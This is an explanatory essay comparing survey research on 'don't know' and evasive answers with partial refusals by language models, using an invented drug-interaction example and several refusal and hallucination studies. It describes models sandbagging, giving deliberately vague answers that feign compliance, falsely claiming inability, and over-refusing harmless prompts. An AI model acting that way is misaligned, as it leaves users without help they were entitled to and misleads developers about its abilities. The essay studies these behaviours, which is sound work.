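# What survey research on evasive answers teaches about partial refusals by language models

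## What a partial refusal is, and the matching problem in surveys

A language model partially refuses a request when it responds but leaves out or weakens part of what the user asked for, whatever the reason. Full answers and plain refusals such as "I can't help with that" are easier to recognize. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. People who agree to an interview still skip questions, say "don't know", or give answers too vague to use, and the interview record seldom shows why.

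In an invented case, a user lists the eight medicines her father takes, with the doses, and asks which pairs interact and how serious each interaction is. Eight medicines make 28 pairs, and the model can check them all. Four possible responses each name the same three interactions without saying how serious they are, and say nothing about the other 25 pairs.

In one case, the model says it is stopping there because the remaining risks depend on kidney function and a wrong grade could hurt the patient. This is caution, which means openly withholding or qualifying an answer because it is uncertain or could do harm. In another, the model fluently explains how doctors grade interactions from minor to severe, but grades none and ends as if it had answered the question. This is evasion, which means seeming to address a question while leaving it unanswered, without saying so. A model may also have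 checked the first few names on the list and stopped. This is low effort, which means falling short because it didn't do the work a full answer needs, rather than because it objected to the request. Or the model writes that nobody can grade interactions from names and doses alone, when it could do so but its training has taught it to avoid medical questions. This is disguised noncompliance, which means withholding help while giving the false impression that one cannot help or has done one's best.

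A reader who sees only the text can partly tell these cases apart, because the model states a limit in the cautious response and the false claim of inability but not in the evasive passage or the half-done check. To distinguish them further, the reader would need to know what the model could have done and why it stopped, which the text doesn't show. Whether the model states a limit is also an unreliable guide, because disguised noncompliance can be silent. For example, a model may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability or understating it, and a sandbagged list of three interactions may match the low-effort list word for word.

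A developer would respond differently to each of these cases. Caution may be what the developer trained for. Low effort is a quality problem. A model that withholds help and claims to have tried is a worse problem, because it casts doubt on everything else the model reports about its own abilities.

Models do give ambiguous responses of this kind. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes "selective engagement", a pattern found by reading replies that took no stance on opinions from a Reddit forum. One user complained of hypocrisy between political groups and pointed to hostile comments online. Models replied that online discussions "can become heated" but did not address the charge of hypocrisy. Such a reply looks responsive, but nothing in it shows whether training had discouraged a verdict or the model had merely responded to the easiest part of the post.

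### Conflicting definitions of the middle category

The split into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal goes back at least to *XSTest* (2023), in which Röttger and colleagues tested models on 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. They counted any mix of refusal and compliance as a partial refusal. Their example is a response that calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Any direct attempt at an answer counted as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant, so the half-done check of the medicines would too. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still uses these three classes.

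Other researchers kept a middle category but defined it differently. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied whether models refuse to insult some demographic groups more readily than others. They define a partial refusal as a text that complies with the instruction but includes a disclaimer, ethical considerations or some element of refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, use the middle category for nearly the opposite kind of text. Their "partial compliance" appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and contains no explicit refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, based a taxonomy of refusals on pragmatics, the study of how people use language to act on one another. They reserve "partial compliance" for a response that delivers a recognizable part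 of the requested output without completing the task.

Suppose the user with the eight medicines gets this reply: "Several of these medicines can affect one another, particularly those that act on blood pressure or clotting. The effects range from mild to serious, depending on dose, timing and general health."

Under Khorramrouz and Levy's annotation guideline, this reply counts as compliance because it addresses the instruction and has no disclaimer or ethical remark that would move it to the middle class. (The stricter definition in the body of their paper requires compliance to completely fulfill the request, and under that wording the reply fits none of their three classes.) For Zheng and colleagues it is a clear case of partial compliance. Their own sample answer is similar, with "several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions" and nothing a reader could act on. Li and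 colleagues would code it as non-compliance because the user asked for pairs and grades and the reply contains neither. Under their rule, coders disregard whether a response is related, safer, more general or otherwise useful.

So the same two sentences count as a full answer, a half answer or no answer. Small changes to the reply shuffle the labels again:

| Invented reply about the medicines | Khorramrouz and Levy | Zheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
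|---|---|---|---|
| General remarks, no disclaimer | Compliance | Partial compliance | Non-compliance |
| Every interaction listed and graded, after a disclaimer | Partial refusal | Full compliance | Full compliance |
| Three interactions named, no word about the rest | Compliance | Partial compliance | Partial compliance |

The labels differ because the three teams measure different things. Khorramrouz and Levy look at the wording around the content, while Li and colleagues look at how much of the requested content the model provides. Zheng and colleagues also look at content, but their definition specifies a cause by using the word "deliberately". They could justify that word in their user study because they had instructed GPT-4o to write the vague answers. When they later had GPT-4o sort the natural responses of nine models into the same classes, neither they nor GPT-4o had information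 on whether any given vagueness was deliberate.

The disagreement extends well beyond these three. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has no middle category for the most common cases. It counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and an on-topic answer without the specifics as refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) classifies a response by whether the user could do what they asked about after reading it, and a long, sympathetic reply that fails this test "deflects". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, excludes much of evasion by definition because it treats responses that ignore or reframe the question as failures to follow instructions. Researchers who need a yes-or-no score put the middle cases on opposite sides. *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts partial fulfillment as compliance, while *Aligning Large Language Model Agents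 with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) counts a partial refusal of a harmless request as a refusal.

These choices change reported refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. It classifies a response as partially compliant only if the response both omits substantive elements and hedges explicitly, so a vague answer without caveats must go in another category. The refusal rate was 30.2% counting only direct and indirect refusals, and 47.3% on the same responses after adding partial compliance and a small number of responses with no usable content.

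Human coders also have trouble identifying partial refusals. Two annotators who labeled 500 responses for Khorramrouz and Levy agreed on 97.21% of refusals but only 48.57% of partial refusals. The second figure rests on few cases, since partial refusals made up less than a tenth of the sample. The three annotators in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) had similar difficulty, disagreeing on about 11% of responses. Many of those responses either asked for clarification or stated a limit on the model's capability and then gave partial help. Automated coding can miss most partial refusals. In *XSTest*, human annotators found them in 21.6% of Llama 2's responses to harmless prompts, while GPT-4 found them in 5.6%.

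People can still apply a definition consistently when it describes something visible. The *XSTest* annotators agreed on at least 93.8% of responses for every model they coded, including Llama 2. But consistently coding a visible feature, such as a refusal followed by an answer, doesn't show what caused it.

### How surveys record a missing answer

Survey methodologists separate two kinds of loss. Unit nonresponse means that a person whom the survey selected never takes part. Item nonresponse is a missing answer to one question from someone who is taking part. The two are linked, since people who at first refuse to participate leave more items unanswered once they do, as Grönemann (2024) notes in *How to Reduce Item Nonresponse in Face-to-Face Surveys?*

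A partial refusal resembles item nonresponse, because the model responds but leaves something out. The omission is harder to see than in a questionnaire, where the questions are numbered and a skipped one leaves a blank. To find what a model left out, someone must first divide the request into parts, here 28 pairs and a grade for each interaction, and fluent prose can hide the gaps.

Interviewers usually record item nonresponse as either a "don't know" (DK), when respondents report having no knowledge or no opinion, or an item refusal, when they openly decline to answer a particular question. In *Between Task Complexity and Question Sensitivity*, Jabkowski and Piekut (2024) examined both for a question on total household income in the European Social Survey, a large cross-national study. This question had more nonresponse than any other in the survey. In 2018, between 20% and 40% of respondents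 in Czechia, Hungary, Ireland, Poland, Switzerland and Spain gave no figure.

Income is a useful case because it is hard to work out and awkward to reveal. The respondent has to add up salaries, benefits and investment returns for everyone in the household, subtract taxes, and then tell a stranger the result. Jabkowski and Piekut link "don't know" answers mainly to the difficulty of the task and refusals mainly to the sensitivity of the question, but acknowledge that the causes often overlap.

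### Where in the process an answer goes missing

The standard account of how people answer survey questions comes from *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski. It has four steps: understanding the question, retrieving information, judging that information, and reporting an answer. Effortmark's *Book review*, written for designers of forms, lists smaller operations within the steps. Understanding includes identifying the information requested, and retrieval includes filling in details missing from memory. Reporting covers fitting the judgment to the available answers and editing it when the topic is sensitive.

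Each kind of missing answer has a usual place in this sequence:

- A genuine DK arises when retrieval or judgment yields nothing to report. The respondent may never have known what a partner earns, or may be unable even to estimate it. Such a DK is a valid answer.
- A DK can also come from satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to pass, to save the effort of finding the best one. The respondent could work out the income but cuts retrieval or judgment short.
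- A refusal usually arises at the reporting step, when the respondent could answer but prefers not to.

The third placement is not clear-cut. Grönemann argues that someone who hears a sensitive question probably goes straight from understanding it to editing, and refuses before forming an honest answer. A refusal therefore does not prove that the person had an answer ready. Grönemann also considers it plausible that some people say "don't know" as a more polite way to refuse. In that case, they decide not to answer at the reporting step but describe a failure of retrieval. This is the closest survey counterpart to disguised noncompliance.

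The four causes of a partial refusal can be placed on the same map. Low effort would cut retrieval or judgment short. Caution would arise at judgment when the model's information is too uncertain, and at reporting when the answer could do harm. Evasion and disguised noncompliance would arise at reporting, since the model has, or could produce, more than it delivers. The map is an analogy, so a language model need not work through four separate steps. It is incomplete even for people. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judges that the four-step model still generates useful research but neglects motivational and social sources of error, which satisficing and conversational accounts help to cover.

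Survey researchers differ in how much they infer from the recorded words. Jabkowski and Piekut fit separate statistical models for "don't know" (DK) answers and refusals, which makes sense only if the labels are evidence of why a respondent didn't answer. Grönemann, using the same European survey, pools them because a DK may be a polite refusal and because harder mental work is associated with more refusals as well as more DKs. He proposes that effort and privacy concerns are independent routes to a missing answer, and that only the stronger one has an effect at any one time. If he is right, an analyst cannot tell from a single missing answer which route produced it.

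The three drug interactions and the 25 missing pairs raise the same question of whether a reader can tell the cause from the visible answer. For survey respondents, the label probably gives some information about the cause, but not enough to settle an individual case. A model's response is longer than "don't know" and may include a stated reason, which gives a coder more evidence. But the model also wrote that reason, and in disguised noncompliance the stated reason is false.

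## Caution: holding back because an answer is uncertain or could do harm

A cautious model gives a true reason for holding back. Either it lacks what it needs to answer reliably, or it has a good answer that could hurt someone.

Dosage questions are hard to assign to one side of this split because both reasons usually apply. Suppose the woman with the list of eight medicines writes again. Her father takes a blood thinner, he missed last night's tablet, and she wants to know how many to give him tonight. The model explains how the drug works but won't give a number without his latest clotting test, since too much could cause a bleed and too little a clot. It takes both uncertainty and possible harm to explain this reply. If she had asked how much to feed her tomato plants, the model would have suggested a rough amount despite a similar gap in its information. And if she typed in the test result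 and the clinic's written instructions, the model could help her with the dose despite the possible harm.

Here the harm would come from a wrong answer, so the potential harm determines how certain the answer has to be. Without the missing test result, it isn't certain enough. Other requests are dangerous because the answer would be right. If someone asks how much of the same drug would kill a man without a doctor noticing, better information only makes the answer more dangerous. Developers can sort the cases by asking whether the model would still hold back if the answer were certain. By that test, the missed tablet is a case of uncertainty, even though the stakes are medical, and the poisoning is a case of harm. A developer can reduce caution about uncertainty by giving the model more information, but how cautious to be about harm is a policy decision.

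### What a person knows and how exact an answer seems to be wanted

Survey respondents make a comparable decision when they say "don't know". Beatty and Herrmann (2002), in *To Answer or Not to Answer*, attribute this decision to three factors: what respondents know, how exact an answer they think the researcher wants, and whether they want to share it.

They call the first factor the cognitive state and divide it into four grades. Information is available if it comes to mind at once, and accessible if it takes effort or a reminder to recall. It is generatable if the person doesn't remember it but can estimate it from other things, and inestimable if there is nothing to base an estimate on. The second factor is an adequacy judgment, in which the person compares what they have with what the question seems to require. The third is communicative intent, which includes the wish to keep something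 private or to make a good impression.

The second factor means that the same knowledge can produce either an answer or a DK. A man who has never seen his partner's payslip may be fairly sure that she earns between 40,000 and 45,000 euros a year. He will pick an answer from a card with broad income bands, but say he doesn't know if the interviewer asks for her exact salary before tax. His memory and willingness to help are the same in both cases, so a researcher who reads the DK as ignorance is attributing an effect of the question to the man.

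*The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys* (Krosnick, 2002) reviews several experiments that fit this account. Some survey questions come with a filter, a phrase that invites people without an opinion to say so. Hippler and Schwarz found that a strongly worded filter led respondents to expect more follow-up questions, and harder ones that required more knowledge. People who could have given a serviceable answer may then decide that theirs isn't good enough. Berger and Sullivan told some respondents that it was "very important that you answer each question". Those respondents gave more no-opinion answers than the others, presumably because the instruction made a half-informed opinion seem inadequate. In a study by McClendon, people who had been offered a no-opinion option reported weaker feelings even on later questions that didn't offer one.

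Krosnick also describes a "don't know" that arises very late in the process of answering. Someone may know that they stand at about 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale and say "don't know" because they can't choose between the two. The recorded answer then contains none of this information, although it is almost everything the researcher wanted.

Beatty and Herrmann's first two factors apply well to a model that holds back because it is uncertain. A user who asks for a rough range and one who asks for a figure to the milligram set different standards, and a well-behaved model would answer the first but hesitate to answer the second. The third factor matches caution about harm only loosely, because respondents who keep something back are usually protecting themselves, while a cautious model is supposed to protect the user or someone else.

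### What a "no opinion" option does

Their account also allows for two opposite mistakes, withholding a usable answer and giving an answer that has no basis. Survey researchers first worried about the second. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people's opinions on well-known public issues changed from one interview to the next, apparently at random. He concluded that people who had no opinion were inventing one because they felt they were expected to have one. The obvious remedy was to tell respondents that having no opinion was fine.

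People readily choose "no opinion" when a survey offers it. In one early experiment that Krosnick describes, Ehrlich gave students 29 items about national and ethnic stereotypes. On the form without "no opinion" and "can't decide" options, every student answered on the opinion scale. On the form with them, an average of 22% of students chose one of those options, ranging from 5% to 57% across items. The experiment couldn't show whether those students had no opinion or just wanted to save effort.

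*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) reports nine split-ballot experiments in three household surveys, in which random halves of a sample got the same question with or without a no-opinion option. If the option removes empty opinions, the remaining answers should be better, for example more consistent when the researchers ask again later, but they were no more consistent. The option attracted people with less education and people who put little effort into answering, and it attracted more of them late in the interview, when respondents tire.

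In one of the tests, interviewers asked people whether they would pay a stated amount in extra taxes for a program to prevent oil spills. The amount varied from person to person, and fewer people agreed as it rose. If people who weren't offered a no-opinion option had been making up their answers, the amount should have mattered less to them, but it mattered just as much to them as to people who were offered the option.

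Evidence that people know more than their DK implies is much older. In 1929 Dunlap and colleagues gave people a true/false test twice, first telling them to leave blank anything they didn't know and then telling them to guess. The score was the number right minus the number wrong, so blind guessing should have added nothing on average, but scores went up. Similarly, forecasts of several Ohio races were more accurate when pollsters asked undecided voters which way they leaned and counted the answer.

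These results don't show that every "don't know" is a disguised answer. The most informative study in Krosnick's review may be one by Gilljam and Granberg, who asked people three questions about building nuclear power plants. Only the first offered a no-opinion option, and 15% took it. Most of those people then answered the other two questions. Their two answers correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.82 for everyone else, and predicted 76% of their later votes in a referendum on nuclear power, compared with 94%. The no-opinion option therefore picked out people with weaker opinions, but it also discarded opinions that predicted most of their votes.

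Krosnick concludes that the vast majority of no-opinion answers don't come from a complete lack of opinion, but his own review includes findings that cast doubt on "vast majority". Smith analyzed surveys that let people choose between having no opinion, being unsure and being unable to express their view. Plain "no opinion" made up 61% of these answers in one survey and 53% in another. Ehrlich traced 77% of no-opinion answers to a lack of interest, information or thought. These figures aren't conclusive either, because people can also tick "no opinion" to get the interview over with. The share of answers that reflect a complete lack of opinion probably depends a good deal on the topic. In one study, the most common reason for no-opinion answers was mixed feelings when the topic was capital punishment and lack of engagement when it was going to church.

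A high rate of "don't know" answers is a fair sign that a question is hard for the public, but it can't show which of the people who said "don't know" were avoiding the effort of answering. Dodd and Svalastoga found in 1952 that when more people gave no opinion on an item, the opinions of those who did answer were less stable, with a correlation of −0.91. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) reports a similar pattern for 161 questions from 11 surveys. The percentage saying "don't know" explained about half the variation between questions in how confident the remaining respondents were.

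### Opinions on laws that don't exist

The opposite mistake, answering without knowledge, is easier to measure because a researcher can ask about something that nobody can know. George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati asked people whether they favored repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third took a side, according to *Other problems with polls*, an online account of errors in survey research. When Bishop offered a "no opinion" option, up to 10% still took a side.

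In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) ran a split-ballot experiment, and then repeated it, to find out why people give opinions on public affairs issues that don't exist. They asked about three invented issues and attribute much of the behavior to pressure to answer, which came partly from the wording of the question and partly from how interviewers dealt with people who said they didn't know. An interviewer who treats "don't know" as a problem to be fixed will get fewer such replies, but some of the answers people give instead will be worthless.

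A few of these respondents may have been guessing sensibly rather than bluffing. Someone who distrusts Congress can reasonably guess that they would dislike an act of Congress with a vague name. But the researcher can't tell that the answer is about Congress in general, and will count it as an opinion on the act. People also need some knowledge of politics to suspect that an act doesn't exist. Less educated people say "don't know" more often on real issues, but Schuman and Presser found in 1980 that better educated people say it more often on obscure or fictitious ones.

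When a survey has no option to decline, people invent opinions, but adding the option leads some people to withhold opinions they have. The rates of both errors depend on what the interviewer seems to reward.

### Why grading teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models produce confident falsehoods partly because developers tune them to do well on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

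The incentive follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Guessing then earns *p* points on average, and saying "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero, however small it is. Their proposed repair is to subtract points for errors and to announce the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* sure, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for guessing becomes

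*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, an error costs three points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

The difference is large over a whole test. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

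| Strategy on the 40 questions it doesn't know | Expected score, errors cost nothing | Expected score, errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 70 | −20 |
| Say "I don't know" | 60 | 60 |

The more honest model scores ten points lower under the first rule but far higher under the second. In Beatty and Herrmann's terms, the penalty specifies how good an answer has to be before it is worth giving, which survey respondents have to infer from the tone of the question. Dunlap's right-minus-wrong scoring from 1929 is the same rule with *t* set at 50%.

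OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model scores two percentage points higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer added a point and each error subtracted one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

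The calculation shows what a score-maximizing model would do, but not how much of any actual model's guessing comes from benchmarks rather than, say, from human raters who like confident answers. Other results show that some kinds of training make models less likely to decline. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets of questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, because they have no known answer, leave out necessary details or rest on a false premise. The false-premise questions resemble survey questions about the fictitious Public Affairs Act. Across the models they tested, larger size helped little, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields that such training concentrates on.

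Some evaluators have changed the scoring. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 factual questions and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining. At its release in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Both tests predate the models of late 2026, so their scores are out of date, but any benchmark that reports only accuracy still treats a wrong answer the same as a declined one.

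Penalties for wrong answers can also be set too high. In the no-opinion experiments, people given an easy way to decline used it on questions they could have answered. Similarly, a model that loses three points for each error and none for abstaining scores best by abstaining whenever it is less than 75% certain. A user who wanted a rough idea would be better served by a best guess with its doubts stated, such as "probably the second one, but check," than by a bare guess or a bare DK. A benchmark that accepts only an answer or an abstention cannot record this kind of response.

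### Training models to answer the safe part

When an answer could do harm, being more certain of it doesn't help, and the developer has to decide how much of it to allow. OpenAI used to train its chat models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. This works badly for requests that have both innocent and dangerous uses. Someone planning a fireworks display and someone building a bomb might ask, in the same words, how much energy is needed to ignite a firework mixture.

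*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. The training is based on judging the output rather than classifying the person. The model may answer directly, answer only in general terms without operational detail, or refuse and point to something safer. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how helpful the response is, another scores how well it follows the safety policy, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

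Because the two scores are multiplied, a low score on either one makes the reward low. Some invented scores between 0 and 1 for the firework question show the effect. Exact ignition figures might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how professionals choose and test igniters, without the figures, might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training on this reward pushes the model toward the most helpful response that the policy allows, which in borderline cases will often be a partial refusal.

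OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its predecessor o3, and ran a controlled experiment with models that differed in their safety training. In both comparisons, the models trained with the new method gave more helpful and safer responses, with the safety gains especially clear on dual-use requests. When these models did break the policy, the breaches were less severe. The controlled experiment is the better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training.

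A safe completion counts as caution if the model mentions what it left out, and as evasion if it presents a general answer as complete. OpenAI says that it trains GPT-5 to explain its reasons when it refuses, and the helpfulness score gives credit for a well-reasoned refusal with safe alternatives. But when the model gives a general answer instead of refusing, the multiplied reward doesn't require it to say that it knows the figures and is leaving them out. The answer could earn a very similar reward with or without that sentence.

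### The partial answer that users prefer

The user study by Zheng and colleagues suggests which of the two users would prefer. The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States, and each person asked four chatbots two prepared questions each. Participants were given a motive to act out for every question, innocent in one case and malicious in the other. The chatbot fully answered one question in each pair and responded to the other with one of four substitutes: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, or what the researchers call partial compliance. Participants rated each of the 3,840 responses on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points each substitute lost, on average, compared with a full answer.

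| Response | Helpfulness | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Perceived compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −2.98 | −2.63 | −4.18 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.08 | −2.19 | −1.10 | −3.39 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.25 | −1.77 | −3.13 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.21 | −0.94 | −1.34 |

Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did on each of these measures. The motive participants were acting out had almost no effect on the ratings overall. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put less effort into detecting bad intent and more into writing thoughtful refusals, using partial compliance as the pattern.

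Partial compliance in their sense is deliberately vague, and they write that it creates "an illusion of compliance". Under a codebook that asks whether the response admits to leaving the question unanswered, this is evasion, so the preferred response is also the dishonest one.

The transparency ratings are the most troubling result. Participants rated how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose, and they scored the vague answer about the same as the refusal with reasons, even slightly higher. Yet the vague answer conceals that the chatbot is withholding anything, while the refusal discloses this and explains why. Participants had not seen a full answer to the same question, so they could judge only how open the response looked. A developer who used such ratings to check for openness would not detect the concealment.

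The pattern changed when participants had a malicious motive. The coefficients in the researchers' more detailed analysis add up to a transparency loss of 1.44 points for the vague answer and 1.22 for the refusal with reasons. Perhaps people who expected the chatbot to hold back were quicker to notice that it had. The difference is small, and the participants were only playing a role.

The questions also favored vague answers. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", which a general answer can largely address, and nobody had to act on what they read. A daughter deciding how much blood thinner to give her parent would quickly find that "the right amount depends on several factors" didn't help her, and she might rate it lower.

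The experiment never showed people the same general information with and without a sentence saying what had been left out, a comparison that would matter more for training. Redirection comes closest, since it openly declines and then offers something related. It lost about twice as many points for helpfulness as the vague answer, but it also supplied different content, so the gap can't be attributed to its honesty. If adding one sentence lowers ratings only slightly, developers can have most of the user satisfaction without concealing what was left out.

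Current training doesn't seem to favor vague answers. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models, when unprompted, used partial compliance less than other ways of withholding. They also tested GPT-4o as a judge and five reward models, which score responses during training in place of human raters. These six often ranked partial compliance last among the four substitutes, and when the motive was malicious, several ranked the bare refusal first. The researchers see this as a gap between training and what users want, but the gap could also be useful, if only by accident. The reward models may score these answers low simply because they are unhelpful, but raising the scores to match user ratings would teach models to hide that they are withholding something.

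Open caution is worth protecting for alignment because it lets users and developers see where a model's answer stops. Several common scores discourage it. Accuracy-only grading rewards a model for guessing, and user ratings reward it for being vague. A refusal count that flags every disclaimer penalizes the reply in which the model explained why it stopped at three drug interactions. A model trained on any of these scores would learn to leave out the sentence telling the daughter that her list was incomplete.

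Rewarding every disclaimer would also be a mistake, since a model could then get credit for unwarranted doubts. Its caution has to be calibrated, which means it should express doubt about the answers it tends to get wrong, and only those. A developer can check this for factual questions by making the model answer anyway and counting the errors. If the model gets 95% of the questions it marked "I'm not sure" right, its caution is depriving users of good answers. If it gets half of them wrong, "I'm not sure" was the most accurate response it could have given and should score better than a guess.

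## Evasion: seeming to answer while leaving the question unanswered

Every sentence in an evasion can be true, and it misleads the user only about whether they got an answer. It differs from an open refusal, which makes clear that the question is unanswered, and from a lie, which gives a false answer.

The daughter might ask whether her father can take ibuprofen for his back along with his blood thinner. An open refusal would be "I'd rather not say, please ask his pharmacist." A false answer would be "Yes, that's fine," because the combination makes bleeding more likely. An evasion would be "Ibuprofen is a common painkiller that reduces inflammation, and it's always worth checking how medicines work together," which is true and on topic but doesn't tell her whether to give him the tablet.

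Researchers who study politicians usually treat evasion as deliberate. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, define it as deliberately avoiding a direct response while appearing to take part properly in the conversation. Since a single model response doesn't reveal intent, this report's definition covers only how the response relates to the question.

### Balanced answers to political questions

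The definition is hardest to apply when a model gives a balanced answer to a contested question. For example, three users might ask about rent control. The first asks for the main arguments on each side, the second asks whether rent control reduces the number of homes for rent, and the third asks how the model would vote on a proposal in the user's city. All three get the same four paragraphs, two in favor and two against, ending with a remark that it depends on your values.

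The response fully answers the user who asked for arguments, but the user who asked about the number of homes wanted research findings and got campaign arguments. If the research points one way, the response makes a fairly settled matter look open. Even if the research is mixed, saying so would have answered the question, but the response covers values instead.

The user asked for a vote and didn't get one. A system that talks to millions of voters has good reasons not to give one, but those reasons justify declining openly, not ending as if it had answered the question. If the model adds "I don't take sides on ballot questions, but these are the strongest arguments," the same four paragraphs count as caution rather than evasion. If it has weighed the arguments and finds them about equal, "I think it's close to a toss-up" is a direct answer.

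Balance alone therefore doesn't show whether a response is evasive. The same balanced text can express a neutral judgment, conceal a judgment, or conceal the lack of one. Survey researchers have the same difficulty interpreting the middle option on a rating scale.

### People who choose the middle box

Many surveys ask people to rate a statement on a five-point scale with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. Analysts usually read the middle answer as a neutral opinion, but it is also true of someone who has no opinion. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2012) tried to find out whether people who chose it were neutral or had no opinion.

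In April and May 2008, the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 3,113 people across Britain. Each person got one of three questions at random: how satisfied they were with the performance of the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified foods outweigh the dangers. The researchers chose these issues because many people would have no opinion on them. Interviewers showed a card with five possible answers. "Don't know" wasn't one of them, but if someone volunteered it, interviewers recorded it without pressing for another answer.

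Anyone who chose the middle answer then got a follow-up question about what they meant. They could say that they didn't really have an opinion, that their opinion was right in the middle, or that neither description fitted. Those who said neither fitted explained themselves in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

Few of the middle answers were neutral opinions. Among people who gave a middle answer, only 16% said their opinion was in the middle on the Commission question, 13% on nanotechnology and 25% on modified foods. After coders sorted the explanations, the researchers reported that between three quarters and nine tenths of the middle answers meant "no opinion", though the researchers' chart shows 69% for modified foods. On the Commission question, 57 people rejected both descriptions of their answer, and 42 of them gave a reason that amounted to having no opinion, most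 often "I don't know".

Sturgis and colleagues call these middle answers "face-saving don't knows". In their account, people are embarrassed to admit ignorance about public affairs, and choosing the middle answer lets them avoid admitting it without saying anything untrue. The answer is evasive because it looks like an opinion but gives the researcher no information about the issue.

The researchers also tested whether people chose the middle answer out of laziness, to avoid working out a view, which should happen most among those who care least about the topic. They compared people who said "don't know" straight away with people who chose the middle answer and later turned out to have no opinion. The second group tended to be more interested, which counts against laziness. On the Commission question, 30% of the first group and 46% of the second said they were fairly or very interested in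 politics. On modified foods, 24% and 36% were interested in science. The difference for nanotechnology was in the same direction but could have been chance (*p* = 0.086). People who think of themselves as interested presumably find it more awkward to have nothing to say.

This pattern may also have arisen because interested people follow instructions more closely, and "don't know" wasn't on the card. To test this, in October 2008 the researchers put the questions about the Commission and modified foods to 2,084 new respondents and showed a random half of them a card that included "don't know". On the Commission question, this raised DKs from 24% to 31%, but the share choosing the middle answer hardly changed, at 25% without the option and 24% with it. The additional DKs came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. On modified foods, the option made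 no clear difference to DKs or middle answers. Offering "don't know" didn't reduce the face-saving answers, and on the Commission question it may have led some people to withhold real opinions, as in the no-opinion experiments that Krosnick and colleagues ran.

Counting these answers as neutral opinions can also distort an analysis. Men seemed more satisfied with the Commission than women until the researchers moved the hidden "don't know" answers out of the middle category. The gap then shrank and lost statistical significance, though partly because the sample fell from 735 to 479.

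Sturgis and colleagues describe their three issues as limiting cases and expect fewer hidden DKs on topics that people know well. They inferred embarrassment from interest in the topic rather than measuring it, and they had no outside evidence, such as later behavior, to confirm that the corrected data were more accurate. "I don't really have an opinion" is also the easiest reply to the follow-up question, so someone who chose the middle box to save effort could give that reply for the same reason. In an earlier study that Sturgis and colleagues discuss, Malhotra and colleagues asked people in the middle which way they leaned, and using their replies didn't make the measure more valid. This makes it less likely that many of these people were hiding a preference.

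The map of the answering process placed evasion at the reporting step because the model has more information than it gives. The face-saving "don't know" shows that this placement needs correcting. The person finds no opinion to report, so the gap arises earlier, and only hiding it happens at the reporting step. A model's fluent passage on how doctors grade drug interactions could likewise hide either withheld information or a lack of it.

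### How politicians avoid questions

Politicians more often know the answer but don't want to give it. Janet Bavelas and colleagues proposed that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) extends this theory to company executives questioned by financial analysts.

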